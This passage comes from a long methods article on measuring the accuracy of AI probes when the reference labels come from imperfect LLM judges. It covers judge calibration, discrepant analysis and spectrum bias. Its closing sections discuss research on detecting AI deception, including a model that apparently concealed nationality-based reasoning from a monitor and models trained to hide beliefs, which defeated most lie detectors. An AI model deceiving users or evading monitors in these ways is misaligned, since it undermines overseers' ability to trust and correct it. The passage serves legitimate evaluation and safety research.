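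They also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots, with between 414 and 494 human votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as trusted labels. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with the plain version and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. The 41 to 49 trusted labels alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so adding labels from these judges, whose Youden indices were between 0.14 and 0.46, brought no visible gain.

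With few trusted labels, it can help to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accepting a small bias in return for less variance. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also estimated separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence.

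### How accurate a method is

In the typhoid example, a blood culture finds 100 of 200 sick patients and wrongly flags nobody. Measured against the culture, a new test that tends to miss the same patients appears 96% sensitive, but its true sensitivity is 80%. Sorting the 1,000 patients by both results gives four groups.

| New test | Culture | Patients | Truly sick | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
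| Positive | Positive | 96 | 96 | 100% |
| Positive | Negative | 144 | 64 | 44.4% |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Negative | Negative | 756 | 36 | 4.8% |

If a researcher knows the culture's error rates exactly and puts them into Staquet and colleagues' formula, the corrected sensitivity is (1 × 0.240 − 0.144)/(0.100 + 1 − 1), again 96%. The corrected specificity is 94%, although the true value is 90%. The formula assumes that the new test detects patients the culture missed as often as patients the culture found. The test detects only 64 of the 100 missed patients, which the researcher cannot work out from the culture's overall error rates.

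The last column does reveal it. If the researcher takes a random sample from each group and finds out who is really sick, the shares give the number of sick patients in each group. The new test's sensitivity is then

(96 + 64) / (96 + 64 + 4 + 36) = 80%

and its specificity is 720/800, or 90%. In general, with v(T,R) for the true share of positives among items with a given verdict and label,

Se_T = Σ_R P(T=1,R) · v(1,R) / Σ_T Σ_R P(T,R) · v(T,R)

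This verdict-specific calibration measures how trustworthy the judge's label is separately for each verdict of the method under test. Chen and colleagues describe a general version in which the meaning of a judge's label may depend on any other known feature of the item. For a probe evaluation, the probe's verdict is the feature to include.

The both-negative group matters most here because it contains 36 of the 100 sick patients that the culture missed. A researcher who checked only the disagreements would never find them.

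Prediction-powered inference can also estimate a method's accuracy, if accuracy means the share of verdicts that are right. The researcher computes how often the probe matches the judge, then corrects that rate using how often the probe matches the trusted labels. Sensitivity needs a ratio of two such estimates, and other measures need more work. For example, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to the share of relevant documents among a search engine's top results, where people label single documents but the score is calculated for a whole query.

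### Why borrowed error rates fall short

When the judge and probe may share errors, there are seven unknowns, and their labels on the full test set provide only three numbers. The share of truly positive examples in each of the four combinations of judge and probe labels provides the other four, so no further assumptions are needed. A judge's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier study provide only two, so two are still missing. No study of the judge alone can provide them, because the covariances between the judge's and probe's errors depend on both.

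A researcher can reuse the trusted labels to evaluate a second probe, as long as the items stay the same. The researcher runs the new probe on those items and computes new shares, without asking people for more labels.

Borrowed error rates do have an advantage for estimating how often a behaviour occurs. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the trusted items have the same mix of positives and negatives as the test set, while the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which half of the answers were correct and trusted sets in which between 25% and 75% were. Of the corrections they tested, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. This requires the judge's error rates to depend only on whether an answer is correct.

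*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined what happens when that condition fails. It compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
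|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw labels put the wrong model ahead, and the shared calibration made the error two to three times as large, with confidence intervals well below zero. Calibrating each model separately avoided this confident error, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly 100 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

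Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a Youden index of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's index, the difference between them, and the interval for that difference. This check detects the problem in the biology case but isn't sufficient. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet a shared calibration still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 or 5.7 points, depending on the judge.

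The damage follows a simple formula. If a researcher applies the judge's rates on an old model to a new one, the estimated share of successes is off by

[π · (change in sensitivity) + (1 − π) · (change in false-alarm rate)] / J_old

where π is the new model's true success rate, and sensitivity is how often the judge accepts a real success. If half of the new model's answers are correct, the false-alarm rate rises by six points and the old Youden index is 0.3, the estimate is ten points too high.

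Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured such changes in 35 coding agents. Each agent tried to fix the same 250 software issues, and the projects' tests determined whether it had succeeded. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged the proposed fixes without seeing the test results. For 20 pairs of successive agent versions, the judged change in success rate differed from the true change by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version increased the average difference to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases.

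Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because the judges' Youden indices were typically only 0.19 to 0.38, and dividing by them magnifies chance errors as well. Li simulated judges that were just as weak but treated all versions alike, and the correction multiplied their error by 1.7 on average. The factor for the real judges was 5.2. The error of a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, but its data were incomplete.

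On the same tasks, the judges were more likely to accept a failed fix from a stronger agent, with an average correlation of 0.82 between an agent's success rate and the acceptance of its failures. Similarly, a better language model could plausibly invent facts that are harder for a hallucination judge to spot. The judge's error rates on Llama-3.1-8B's answers are therefore a poor basis for correcting a probe's scores on a newer model's answers.

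### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Trusted labels on a random sample are enough to remove the bias, even without a judge. Using the judge's labels as well may reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how large this saving can be. Let s be 1 when the probe's verdict is true, and s̃ be 1 when the verdict matches the judge's label. If ρ is the correlation between s and s̃, then even unlimited judge labels are worth no more than multiplying the number of trusted labels by

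1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge is no more accurate than the method it evaluates and is right at least half of the time, ρ² can't exceed one half, so using the judge reduces the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

The theorem compares the method's accuracy with how often s and s̃ agree. For yes-or-no labels, this agreement rate equals the judge's accuracy, because s and s̃ agree exactly when the judge is right. In that case, the method matches the judge whenever it matches the truth, and misses both otherwise. When the judge is wrong, the method matches either the judge or the truth but not both, so s and s̃ differ.

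The limit applies to unbiased accuracy estimates that use a random sample of trusted labels and only s and s̃ for each item. It doesn't apply when the judge is clearly better than the method. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the method, the maximum factor for prediction-powered inference is 2/ε, so a judge with half the method's error rate could reduce the number of trusted labels needed by up to three-quarters. Sampling separately from easy and hard items can also beat the limit, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely did for the strongest models. In their tests on MMLU, a set of exam questions, yes-or-no judge labels gave a factor above two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

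A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. Trusted labels keep errors shared by the judge and the probe from biasing the result, but those errors still reduce the saving. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 entities, where the judge is 90% accurate and the probe 88%, the saving is a factor of 1.75 with independent errors and 1.23 with heavily shared errors. Calibrating within the four groups also uses the probe's verdict, which raises these factors to 2.2 and 1.4.

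The Rogan-Gladen correction can require more human labels than estimating prevalence from human labels alone. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction never beats human labels alone unless both exceed about 85%. At 90%, it helps only if the prevalence is between 17% and 83%, which excludes most rare behaviours. None of seven judges met the formula's condition on votes comparing chatbots, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

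In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers. Calibrating a judge took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

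The correction helps even less in comparisons between two versions of a system, because both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, leaving little difference for the judge to predict. With 80 labelled tasks, tuned prediction-powered inference narrowed Li's confidence intervals by about 5%.

### When the trusted labels are wrong

Human labels and automatic tests can also be wrong. Li also used a collection of web-agent runs in which two experts reviewed 84 runs and agreed on 89.3% of them. In the coding study, a separate model disputed the test result for 23% of sampled fixes that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, 49% of those that passed but that most judges rejected, and only 3% of those where all judges agreed with the tests. That model may share the judges' errors, so these percentages are not error rates for the tests, but they suggest that some of the verdicts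 counted as judge errors were correct.

How much such mistakes matter depends on the target. If H is the human label, prediction-powered inference for a behaviour's frequency has an expected value of

E(R) + E(H − R) = E(H)

The judge's labels cancel out, so the estimate is the share of items that human reviewers would label positive. Their errors affect the estimate in the same way whether or not the judge shares them. If the researcher knows the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the human labels removes the bias.

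Measuring the judge's error rates requires more, because the judge looks more accurate than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the human reviewers. Choi and colleagues extend their method to fallible human labels on the condition that the reviewers and the judge err independently among items with the same true status. Verdict-specific calibration needs a stronger condition, because it uses human labels to find the true share in each of the four groups. Correcting those shares for human error requires the reviewers' error rates to be the same in all four groups, so their errors can't depend on the judge's label or the probe's verdict.

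Small error rates among human reviewers can have a large effect on a probe's measured sensitivity. Suppose 20% of entities are invented, and reviewers catch 98% of these but wrongly call 3% of real entities invented. A probe with a true sensitivity of 80% then appears to have a sensitivity of 72% if its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, or 82% if it flags every real entity that they wrongly call invented.

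Hiding the judge's and the probe's labels from reviewers removes the most direct source of dependence, but hiding them doesn't help if everyone relies on the same evidence. A reviewer who searches the web for the county surveyor will find as little as Claude did. For entities with no online record, reviewers need other sources, such as library catalogues or archives, or at least the option to record that they could not tell. A second, more thorough review of a random subset would show how often the first reviewers were wrong.

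### A sampling plan for a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know the sensitivity and specificity of a hallucination probe at a fixed threshold. The judge and the probe have both labelled all 50,000 entities in the test set. The table below uses the shares from the hypothetical set with heavily shared errors, and its last column shows how many of the 400 trusted labels go to each group.

| Probe | Judge | Share of entities | Truly invented | Trusted labels |
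|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented | 21.8% | 72% | 80 |
| Invented | Real | 2.2% | 9% | 20 |
| Real | Invented | 4.2% | 52% | 60 |
| Real | Real | 71.8% | 2.5% | 240 |

Most of the trusted labels go to entities that both the judge and the probe classify as real. Few entities in this group are invented, but each label represents about 150 entities, so finding one more or one fewer invented entity can change the estimated sensitivity by more than a percentage point.

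The researcher doesn't know the fourth column in advance. A pilot of about 20 labels per group gives a rough estimate, and a poor estimate only makes the intervals wider. The researcher has to choose entities at random within each group. Reviewers should receive all the chosen entities in one shuffled list, without the judge's or probe's labels. The researcher then multiplies each group's share of inventions by the group's size and computes sensitivity and specificity as in the typhoid example.

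This table gives 95% intervals for different budgets, each divided in the same proportions, and compares them with the intervals from the same number of random human labels without a judge.

| Trusted labels | Sensitivity, four groups | Sensitivity, human labels alone | Specificity, four groups | Specificity, human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.1 points | ±12.4 points | ±3.4 points | ±4.6 points |
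| 400 | ±6.4 points | ±8.8 points | ±2.4 points | ±3.3 points |
| 800 | ±4.6 points | ±6.2 points | ±1.7 points | ±2.3 points |
| 1,600 | ±3.2 points | ±4.4 points | ±1.2 points | ±1.6 points |

Using the judge reduces the number of trusted labels needed here by almost half. A simple random sample of 400, sorted into the four groups afterwards, is nearly as good, estimating sensitivity to within ±6.9 points. It is also better for comparing several probes, since each probe divides the entities differently.

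Some published examples suggest that fewer trusted labels are enough. Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate in their example is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. With the same judge and a true rate of one third, 200 labels give an interval about 21 points wide.

The planned confidence intervals can also be too narrow because entities from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. With five labels per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the researcher needs 1.8 times as many labels as if they were independent. Labeling only one entity per answer avoids this problem.

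The judge may also have selected the entities in the test set, as Claude did for Obeso and colleagues. Sampling from its list cannot recover fabricated entities that it left out. To find those, reviewers would have to read some complete answers and mark the entities themselves.

Scores are hardest to correct when the property is rare. Suppose the judge and the probe both label 90% of the test set as real, and reviewers check 240 entities from that group and find no inventions. By the rule of three, a standard approximation, the true share of inventions in the group could be as high as 3/240, or 1.25%, which is 1.1% of all entities. If the inventions the probe detects make up 1.6% of all entities, its sensitivity could be as low as 59%. To rule out a sensitivity below 90%, reviewers would have to check about 1,500 entities from that group and find no inventions.

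## Rechecking disagreements and dropping doubtful items

Because human review is expensive, researchers may recheck only the items on which the method and the judge disagree, or drop items that seem too doubtful to label. Both practices make a test set look cleaner, but they can also make a method look better than it is.

### A third opinion on the disagreements

Suppose a researcher reviews a probe's apparent mistakes, finds that the judge mislabeled many of them, corrects those labels and recomputes the score. Epidemiologists call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. In their version, a third test settles each disagreement between the new test and the reference, and nobody checks the items where the two agree.

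In this example, 100 of 1,000 items are truly positive. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. The third test is a human reviewer who never makes a mistake. The table gives average counts, so some are not whole numbers.

| Probe | Judge | Items | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
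| Positive | Positive | 76.5 | 72 | 4.5 |
| Positive | Negative | 93.5 | 8 | 85.5 |
| Negative | Positive | 58.5 | 18 | 40.5 |
| Negative | Negative | 771.5 | 2 | 769.5 |

The probe's sensitivity is 76.5/135, or 57%, when measured against the judge's labels. If the reviewer checks only the items that the probe flags and the judge does not, eight labels change to positive and the sensitivity becomes 84.5/143, or 59%. This barely helps, because the judge's 40.5 false alarms that the probe didn't flag still count as misses by the probe.

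If the reviewer checks all 152 disagreements, those false alarms disappear too. The sensitivity becomes 84.5/102.5, or 82%, which is above the true 80%. The remaining errors are the ones that the judge and the probe share. With a for their shared false alarms, m for their shared misses, TP for the positives that the probe catches and P for all positives, the measured sensitivity is

(TP + a) / (P + a − m) = (80 + 4.5) / (100 + 4.5 − 2) = 82%

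The shared false alarms count as correct catches, and the shared misses are left out of the positives. Both errors raise the probe's measured sensitivity, so this method never understates it, even with a perfect reviewer. The method never understates specificity either, which it measures here as 90.5% instead of 90%.

The overstatement is small because the errors are independent. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 entities with heavily shared errors, the probe's sensitivity against the judge's labels was 84%. Rechecking every disagreement would raise it to 91%, further from the true 80%.

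An unreliable reviewer can distort the results more. If a coin flip settled the 152 disagreements, the probe's measured sensitivity would be 81%, which happens to be nearly right, but its measured specificity would be too high, at 94%. Agreement between the probe and the revised labels would rise from 85% to 92%. With the perfect reviewer it rises only to 90%, because that reviewer sides with the probe in fewer than a third of the disagreements. A reviewer who always sided with the probe would raise it to 100%. Better agreement after a recheck is therefore not evidence that the recheck was accurate.

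### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Discrepant analysis became controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories were adopting tests that detect chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, by copying the bacteria's DNA. The established reference was culture, which misses many infections. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (Green and colleagues, 1998) explains that a more sensitive test will therefore be positive on many specimens from infected people who were uninfected according to the reference. Counting these results as false alarms would make the new test look less accurate than it is, so laboratories retested the specimens and reclassified the confirmed ones as infected.

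The statistician Alula Hadgu objected that this lets the new test's results influence who counts as infected, which biases the evaluation in that test's favour. The microbiologist Alexander McAdam also criticised this bias in *Discrepant Analysis: How Can We Test a Test?* (2000). Because only the disagreements are retested, retesting can increase agreement but never reduce it. The confirming test was often another DNA test, which could also share the new test's errors.

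Defenders replied that the uncorrected figures are also biased, possibly more so. Green and colleagues compared the two biases. For sensitivity, which bias is larger depends on the specificity of culture. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 people are infected and culture finds 70 of them. The new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and its errors are independent of culture's. A perfect third test checks only the specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture.

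| Specificity of culture | Sensitivity before retesting | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| 99% | 80% | 85% | 95% | 98% |

Retesting corrects the specificity in both rows. If culture never raises a false alarm, the sensitivity was already correct and retesting inflates it, but with even a 1% false-alarm rate, the sensitivity was too low and retesting brings it closer to the truth. The defence is reasonable for some tests, but a researcher needs to know the reference's error rates to tell which ones. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, similarly conclude that neither the original nor the resolved figures are always less biased.

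The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates diagnostic tests, advises against revising a study's results after retesting only the disagreements. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test detects 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. Its sensitivity appears to be 91% when measured against an imperfect reference, and 98% after a perfect third test settles the nine disagreements and the table is revised. The revised figure is too high mainly because both tests missed the same six patients, who were not retested because the tests agreed. The FDA advises researchers to publish the original table and list any retest results separately.

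Some laboratories follow this advice. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports what further tests found on the disputed samples but leaves the accuracy figures unchanged. Others still recalculate these figures. In *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a study of a chlamydia and gonorrhoea test in Chinese hospitals, DNA sequencing confirmed the new test's chlamydia result in only 3 of 11 disputed urine samples. The published sensitivity after the disputes were resolved is nevertheless 100%.

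### Checking some of the agreements

Checking a random sample of the agreements as well fixes this, as in verdict-specific calibration. In the example with 1,000 items, the reviewer could check all the disagreements, all the items that both the judge and the probe flag, and a random 200 of the roughly 771 that neither flags. Each positive the reviewer finds in that sample represents almost four positives among the 771.

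Only two of those 771 items are truly positive, so the sample contains neither of them about 55% of the time, one 38% of the time, and both 7% of the time. The estimated sensitivity in these cases is 82%, 79%, and 76% respectively. The estimates average 80% over repeated samples, so the bias is gone, although a single study can still be a few percentage points off.

Hawkins and colleagues derived the standard errors for this design and applied them to invented data on 3,000 specimens. In these data, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 90% when compared with an imperfect reference test. Applying a perfect third test to 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of new and reference test results raises the estimate to 95.6%. Applying it only to the specimens on which the first two tests disagreed would have given 98.6%. By their calculation, the 800 extra tests are as informative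 as about 1,450 tests on specimens chosen without regard to the first two results.

Choosing what to check causes verification bias unless the analysis accounts for the choice. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) describes the usual form, in which patients who test positive on the new test are more likely to receive the reference test, and researchers leave out those who don't receive it. This overstates sensitivity and understates specificity.

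The same thing could easily happen to a probe in use, because people tend to check the items it flags. Suppose reviewers check all 170 items that the probe flags in the example and a random tenth of the 830 that it passes. They find 80 positives among the flagged items and, on average, two among the passed items they check. Counting only checked items gives a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, and a specificity of 47%. Counting each checked item from the passed group ten times restores the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%.

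### Combining several judges by a fixed rule

A composite reference combines several imperfect tests by a rule that researchers fix in advance. For the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, for example, the reference can combine a culture, a tissue examination and a test for one of the bacterium's enzymes. Researchers apply the same rule to every item, whatever the new test found, so a composite reference avoids the main fault of discrepant analysis.

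The choice of rule matters a lot. This table shows the same probe's scores on the same 1,000 items, but with two or three judges, each with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. All errors are independent, and the probe's true sensitivity and specificity are still 80% and 90%.

| Rule for the reference label | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 57% | 89% |
| Positive if either of two judges flags the item | 47% | 90% |
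| Positive only if both judges flag it | 78% | 89% |
| Positive if at least two of three judges flag it | 76% | 90% |
| Both judges must agree; other items dropped | 78% | 90% |

Only a tenth of the items are positive, so false alarms are the main problem, and a strict rule removes nearly all of them. Counting an item as positive when either judge flags it combines both judges' false alarms and is worse than using one judge.

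The improvement depends on the judges making independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models. At that correlation, the apparent sensitivity under the both-judges rule would be 67% instead of 78%.

Dropping the items on which the judges disagree removes about a tenth of the test set, including 18 of the 100 positives, though it looks like the best rule in the table. The table is based on the assumption that the probe does as well on those items as on the rest. If those items are also hard for the probe, dropping them makes it look better than it is. A composite that labels every item keeps the hard cases but mislabels some of them.

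A composite also loses its advantage if the method under test contributes to it. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019) lists the rules that chlamydia studies have used to decide who is infected. In one comparison of four DNA tests, a woman counted as infected if at least two of the four were positive on any type of specimen, so each test helped set the standard it was judged against.

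If the label is the majority vote of two judges and a probe that flags items by coin flip, this worthless probe appears to have a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 53%, because its vote decides the label whenever the judges disagree. The FDA also warns against a subtler problem, letting the new test's result determine whether to run another reference test. It is fine to add a second judge when the first one's answer is uncertain, but not because the probe disagrees with that answer.

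### Discarding labels that fail a recheck

In their hallucination study, which proposed the detector based on max pooling, Fujikawa and Sato recheck answers to short questions only if GPT-5 mini first judges them hallucinated. The model makes the first judgment by comparing the answer with a reference answer, and the second from its own knowledge, without the reference. Fujikawa and Sato drop the answer if the second judgment is "factual".

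In their check against human labels on TruthfulQA, this rule removed 147 of 2,000 answers. The judge's false-alarm rate of 8.5% (83 of 980 correct answers) comes from the 1,853 that remained. All 147 discarded answers had also been flagged at first. If all of them were in fact correct, the false-alarm rate before discarding was

(83 + 147) / (980 + 147) = 20.4%

If all of them were incorrect, the rate before discarding was also 8.5%. The true rate is between these values, and looking up the 147 human labels would show what it is. The 8.5% is still the right rate for answers that pass the filter, but it shouldn't be used for GPT-5 mini without the recheck.

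The filter affects the detector's own test sets more. It removed up to a quarter of all answers on SQuAD, compared with about 3% on TriviaQA. Every discarded answer was initially labelled hallucinated, so the share of hallucination labels that failed the recheck is higher. The published counts imply that GPT-5 mini reversed 26% of its hallucination labels on the SQuAD test answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 33% on those from Mistral-Nemo-12B and 43% on those from Llama-3.3-70B. The models answered without seeing the passages the questions are about, so some of these answers may have been reasonable but different from the expected one.

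A detector in use would also have to score answers like the discarded ones. On SQuAD, the max-pooling detector for Llama-3.3-70B has an AUC of 0.88 on the remaining answers. If the 1,386 discarded test answers were all correct and the detector couldn't distinguish them from hallucinations, its AUC on the full set would be 0.74. That is a pessimistic case, but the researchers could test it with little extra work by running the detector on the discarded answers and having people label a sample of them.

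On the long LongFact answers, the filter removed only 1.4% to 6.6%. Fujikawa and Sato say the two judgments differ less often there because both rely on GPT-5 mini's own knowledge. The low removal rate therefore doesn't mean the labels are better. If GPT-5 mini has learned a wrong date, it will probably reject the correct one both times.

### Testing only on clear cases

McKenzie and colleagues filtered their test sets for a different reason, to get unambiguous labels for their probe of high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation and its own confidence in that rating, each from 1 to 10. They dropped every conversation with a stakes rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, then balanced each test set so that half of its conversations were high-stakes.

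Such a filter probably removes many wrong labels, since judges make more mistakes on borderline cases. But it also removes the cases that a probe is most likely to get wrong. Medical researchers call the result spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. A test looks more accurate when a study includes only clearly healthy and severely ill people.

A simple calculation shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose stakes ratings from 1 to 10 are all correct and equally common, and a conversation is high-stakes if its rating is 6 or more. A probe estimates the rating with normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. It classifies 84% of all conversations correctly, but the same probe gets 95% right when conversations rated 4 to 7 are dropped.

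McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Both figures would probably be lower on unfiltered conversations. The filtering may also favor the monitor, because conversations that were clear to GPT-4o are likely to be clear to another language model but might not be to a probe.

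The filter also matters for the recommended system, in which the probe screens every conversation and passes those it classifies with the least confidence to a larger model. This combination did better than either part alone for the same amount of compute. But ambiguous conversations would test it hardest, and many of them were missing from the test sets.

Not every dropped item causes this problem. Stahlmann and colleagues distinguish results that nobody can interpret, such as a blurred scan, from results that fall between positive and negative. If a technical fault unrelated to the content cuts off a judge's reply, dropping the item only makes the score less precise. But if the judge can't decide, the item is probably a hard one, and dropping it changes what the score measures.

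For new tests that return unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating accuracy twice, once with those results counted as positive and once as negative. Researchers can do the same with a judge's unclear labels. Obeso and colleagues, for example, counted entities labeled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, and could also report their probe's score with those entities counted as supported. If the two scores are close, the doubtful labels hardly matter. If they are far apart, a few hundred human labels would be best used on a random sample of the doubtful items, in addition to the random sample from the rest.

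## Labels whose meaning is not settled

Claude's label for the county surveyor is a mistake if "hallucinated" means that Llama made the name up, but correct if it means that a web search can't support the name. Obeso and colleagues counted "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so their labels fit the second meaning better. Most readers will assume the first.

The corrections for judge errors assume that D, the truth, has one meaning and that the judge sometimes gets it wrong. But two labels can also disagree because the labellers define D differently, and in the data this looks the same as an error. Examining the item carefully enough should resolve an error, whereas a disagreement about the definition would remain even if both labellers knew everything about the item.

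Suppose a test set contains 1,000 replies from a language model. In 100 of them the model tries to mislead its user, in 100 it plays a character who lies, and the other 800 are honest. A probe flags 90 of the attempts to mislead, 30 of the in-character lies and 40 of the honest replies. The probe's sensitivity is 60% (120/200) when measured against a judge that counts in-character lies as deceptive, and 90% (90/100) when measured against reviewers who don't. These figures differ because the judge and the reviewers define deception differently, not because either has mislabelled anything. But a researcher who treated the reviewers' labels as trusted would "correct" the 60% to 90% and conclude that the judge has a false-alarm rate of 11% (100/900). The corrected figure uses the reviewers' definition, which may not be the one the researcher wanted.

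### The case that deception labels are lacking

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test detectors of strategic deception. An AI system deceives strategically when it tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Measuring a detector's accuracy requires examples that we can confidently label deceptive or honest. That label depends on what the model believes and wants, and for current models we often can't establish either. The authors don't claim that detectors fail, and a detector might work well without anyone being able to show it.

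The argument depends mostly on the claim about beliefs and wants. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour. We can usually guess what an animal wants, so we can infer what it believes from its actions. We are unsure what a language model wants or believes, and its apparent beliefs change with the prompt. People's actions can also show that they don't believe what they say, but a chat model only produces words. On this view, there may sometimes be no fact about which belief the model holds, in which case even a perfect judge would have no correct label to give.

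Their case studies show how one output can support several labels. In one experiment by other researchers, a model learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit without intending to deceive.

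Roleplay causes a different problem, because a model that says something false in character may not be lying. A prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK's procedure would label this answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, three of them judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so this is only weak evidence about what they "thought" while answering the MASK prompts.

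A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it hard to make Gemini drop this claim, whereas telling the model to stop roleplaying nearly always worked after MASK prompts. They conclude that Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen, in which case it was not lying. But as they point out elsewhere, a model that was trying to maintain a lie would also repeat it under questioning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the label is uncertain than that Gemini was honest.

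They also consider five ways around the problem.

| Workaround | Attraction | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Easier to produce than strategic deception | What the model believes, and whether fiction counts as false |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is easy to label | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
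| Train a known belief or a habit of lying into a model | Researchers know what they trained for | Whether the model acquired a belief or only a response |
| Study models that act in realistic settings | Actions can contradict words | Which of many possible explanations is right |
| Train on simple cases and hope the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Whether it did, without labelled hard cases |

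### Replies to the argument

In an online discussion of *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, one commenter who also works on lie detection agreed that the problems are real but defended the first workaround, arguing that experiments can establish whether a model believes many factual statements. Another commenter questioned the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver, because a person has a real character to return to but a language model may have only a default one. On this view, the important question for safety is whether the model would drop the role if the stakes were real. That question is reasonable, but the answer is at least as hard to label.

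*Telling FIBS* (2026) follows the first workaround. It targets cases where a model states something it believes to be false, and it lists conditions under which a model counts as believing a statement. A judge could label some cases from the transcript alone. However, this property is narrower because it excludes statements that are true but misleading, which a strategic deceiver could easily rely on.

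*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) addresses the third workaround. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, and a lie detector does not flag the statement. The detector may have missed a lie, or the model may now believe what it says. The paper reviews seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and, for most of them, finds limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

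The researchers then trained 13 models of their own and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Some of the models learned to assume the user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked that this belief carried over to new tasks, such as translating into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on Qwen 3.6 27B showed the intended assumption in 78% of such cases.

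Three of the four lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models instructed to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for another, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the examples, which gave the judge an advantage.

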